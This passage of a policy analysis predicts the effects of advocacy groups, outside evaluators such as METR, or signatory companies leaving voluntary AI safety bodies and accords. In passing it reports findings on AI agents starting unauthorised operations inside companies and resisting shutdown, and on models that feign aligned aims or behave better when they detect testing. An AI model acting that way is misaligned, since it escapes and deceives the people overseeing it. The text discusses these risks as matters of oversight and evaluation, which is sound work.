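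The working group has discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, for a leadership role, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible science adviser. Organisers had not yet approached every candidate, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Nobody has reported an offer to a consumer or rights group. Any such offer will probably be for an advisory seat.

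If several groups decline that seat, or take it and then quit together, the body will probably launch or carry on anyway, and its standards probably won't change on the point the groups objected to. The companies need each other's agreement and good technical staff, and they can get both without advocates.

A civil society walkout would probably change state law little. The groups that sponsored California's SB 53 had no seat on any voluntary body, and the state lawmakers most involved don't seem to treat a voluntary pact as a substitute for law. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked for an industry-wide pact in September, after the Hugging Face breach. By then SB 53, which Wiener wrote, had been in force for eight months.

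A refusal might have slightly more effect in Congress. ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) describes the White House's March 2026 recommendation that Congress support industry-led standards and create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. Having consumer groups on a standards body's board would help supporters promote that policy. The groups could deny them that help by refusing to join, but that alone probably wouldn't lead to a statute.

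If Congress gave the body legal power, it would become worthwhile for civil society groups to stay and fight for influence from inside. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that FINRA, the companies' model for the body, works only because a federal agency oversees it.

The prediction is wrong if the organisers postpone the launch or offer advocates voting seats, and give the refusal as their reason. It is also wrong if the sponsor of a state or federal bill cites the refusal as grounds for the bill and it then passes.

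A group also loses less by refusing to join than by walking out. In the worked example at the start, the group lost a lot by leaving because it had been making the code stronger. A group that never joined has won no protections that it could lose, so even a small rise in the chance of a law would justify staying away.

### If an outside assessor resigns

The nearest precedent is EFF's departure from the Global Network Initiative. EFF left because companies could not legally show it what it needed to see, and the initiative continued with its other members. A developer that lost an assessor could probably continue with others too. Anthropic already has evaluators besides METR, and in October it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI has four assessors. The White House accord calls only for an external auditor or evaluator, so a company could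 replace a demanding one with a more lenient one and still keep its promise.

If METR resigned over redactions, for example, the company would probably name a replacement or give the work to an existing assessor within about three months. The disputed terms would likely stay mostly the same. The assessment would probably get worse, and outsiders would have trouble measuring by how much.

An assessor's resignation has a better chance of affecting law than a boycott by advocacy groups. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If an assessor resigned in 2027 and described exactly what the company had withheld, Illinois legislators would have a concrete example before the first audit. They would be more likely to amend the rules on auditors' access than to pass a new law. In Congress, the resignation would help opponents of Anthropic's draft bill, which would let evaluators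 work without a licence. A federal statute within a year still looks unlikely, since Trump opposes new safety rules and can veto a bill.

The prediction would be wrong if the company conceded on access to bring the assessor back, because the exit would then have had more effect than any critic's exit in the table. It would also be wrong if the company abandoned outside assessment altogether and no legislator took it up, because the exit would then have had less effect than predicted.

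If METR and Apollo Research both left OpenAI over the same restriction, the case would look more like the alcohol forum, because few organisations could do their work and those few would know why they had left. OpenAI would then be unlikely to replace them quickly.

### If a company withdraws

Microsoft and Amazon attended the September event for the White House accord but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The other six companies went ahead without them. A signatory's departure would draw far more attention than a company's absence from the start, especially because Trump had told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

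If one of the six withdrew, at least one other would likely weaken its promises within a year and cite competition as the reason. Developers already cite competition as a reason not to pause alone, and a rival's departure would strengthen that argument. The accord itself would probably formally remain in place.

A departing company might lose some legal protection. Austin reads the accord as close to a "soft antitrust waiver", because it approves regular meetings at which competitors set standards together. The FTC is investigating several signatories, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the administration's AI task force. But weeks before the signing, Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. A company that left to move faster would therefore have little to fear from this administration, though one that left because the accord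 was too weak might have more.

State legislators will probably respond more strongly to this exit than to the other two. A company's open refusal is the kind of evidence California's Attorney General used. Malhotra and colleagues also found that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when every company joined, and the refusal means that is no longer the case. At least one state bill will probably cite the withdrawal within a year. Congress is more likely to hold hearings than to pass a law. The prediction is wrong if the remaining signatories keep their promises for a year, or if no state sponsor mentions the withdrawal.

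An exit can have these effects only if people know about it. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that AI agents inside a company might start running without its knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that participants could "exit silently" at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. If a fifth company had started and dropped out before then, the public would not know. A silent exit is by far the safest kind for a company because legislators cannot cite it.

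### How far an assessor resembles an advocate

An assessor's expertise is harder to replace than a consumer group's signature. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also wants them to be independent of the company and hold no equity in it. Few organisations qualify. METR has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

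Assessors have also had some success by objecting without leaving. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) then said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in line with METR's updated review. The nine advocates who left in 2015 got no comparable response from the trade associations in 16 months of meetings.

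This gives assessors more bargaining power than the privacy advocates had, but it may not make a threat to leave more believable. In the model of Clark, Golder and Golder, such a threat works when the host values the member and the member would lose little by leaving. The advocates had little to lose, but the trade associations could manage without them. Anthropic, by contrast, has good reason to want METR's approval, but if METR left, it would lose access to unreleased models and therefore to much of what it exists to study.

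An assessor that stops working with a frontier AI company loses access to information that no public body is sure to have. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but it has no legal power to make companies share them and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The EU's AI Office can demand access, but lawyers disagree about whether its powers cover models that a company is still researching. By contrast, when EFF left the facial recognition talks in 2015, it could still study the technology about as well as before.

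The other weak point is where groups can turn after they leave. When the privacy advocates gave up on the federal process, the states were free to legislate. Federal pre-emption could stop states from doing the same for AI, and then groups, however they left, would have to persuade Congress and a president who might veto the bill. They could still complain to the AI Office under the EU's AI Act, but it would apply European law, which may not cover the promise a company broke in America.

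Public opinion is unlikely to make up for a legislature that is unreceptive to regulation. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." A walkout partly serves to tell people that a code is worth less than they thought. If most people already want more than a code, they need less persuading, and the obstacle is passing a bill.

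The slow pace of legislation also counts against leaving. Californians waited almost seven years after the summer of 2013 for an enforceable privacy signal. METR's pilot found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations in early 2026 but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected these operations to become substantially harder to stop within months, so a law that took similarly long and arrived in 2033 would be little use against them.

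### The argument over staying

Apollo Research gives three reasons for working inside companies. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. An assessor that sees only the finished product would struggle to address any of these problems.

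METR's history suggests that patience can improve the terms of its work with AI companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots" under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it had found. By 2026 four companies had accepted an industry-wide report that did not need their approval. METR called this later pilot "an excellent step forward". Progress has been uneven. Anthropic made heavy redactions in October, but METR could at least tell readers about them.

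Staying also has drawbacks, which METR has described publicly. It wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. One reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

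Gyges goes further and thinks the arrangement does harm. He called the idea that METR could restrain the company "so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight". On that view, an assessor's presence lets a company claim supervision it doesn't have. Reporters Without Borders had a similar fear about lending its name to the EU code. METR has been open about its limits, which weakens the objection.

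Advocacy groups have given different reasons for staying out. A coalition that objected to the Biden-era pledges wanted enforcement of existing laws, bright-line rules, and the burden of proof placed on AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*. Access Now, in its resignation letter to the Partnership on AI, said it supported red lines "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach." Frontier safety frameworks are risk-based almost by definition, so a group with that view would object to the premise of a meeting to draft one.

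Many civil society groups would currently settle for seeing the documents. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House shares its framework for vetting frontier models only with selected companies. In September, a group of AI policy advocates wrote to Trump in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework "must be public". They had no role to withdraw from, so publicity was about the only pressure they could apply.

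The earlier cases give advocacy groups little reason to accept an advisory seat with no vote and no right to see drafts. Assessors have more reason to stay, as long as they can publish their conclusions and say whether the missing evidence would have changed them. Once a company takes away that right, readers can no longer tell a clean report from a censored one, and they may trust a censored report because of the assessor's name.

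An assessor could make its threat to leave more believable by publishing, before any dispute, the restrictions that would make it resign. Staying on under those restrictions would then damage its reputation, and the company would know this when it decided what to redact. EFF also named a condition, surveillance reform, but for returning to the Global Network Initiative rather than for leaving it. An assessor that named its conditions in advance could use them as leverage while it still had access.
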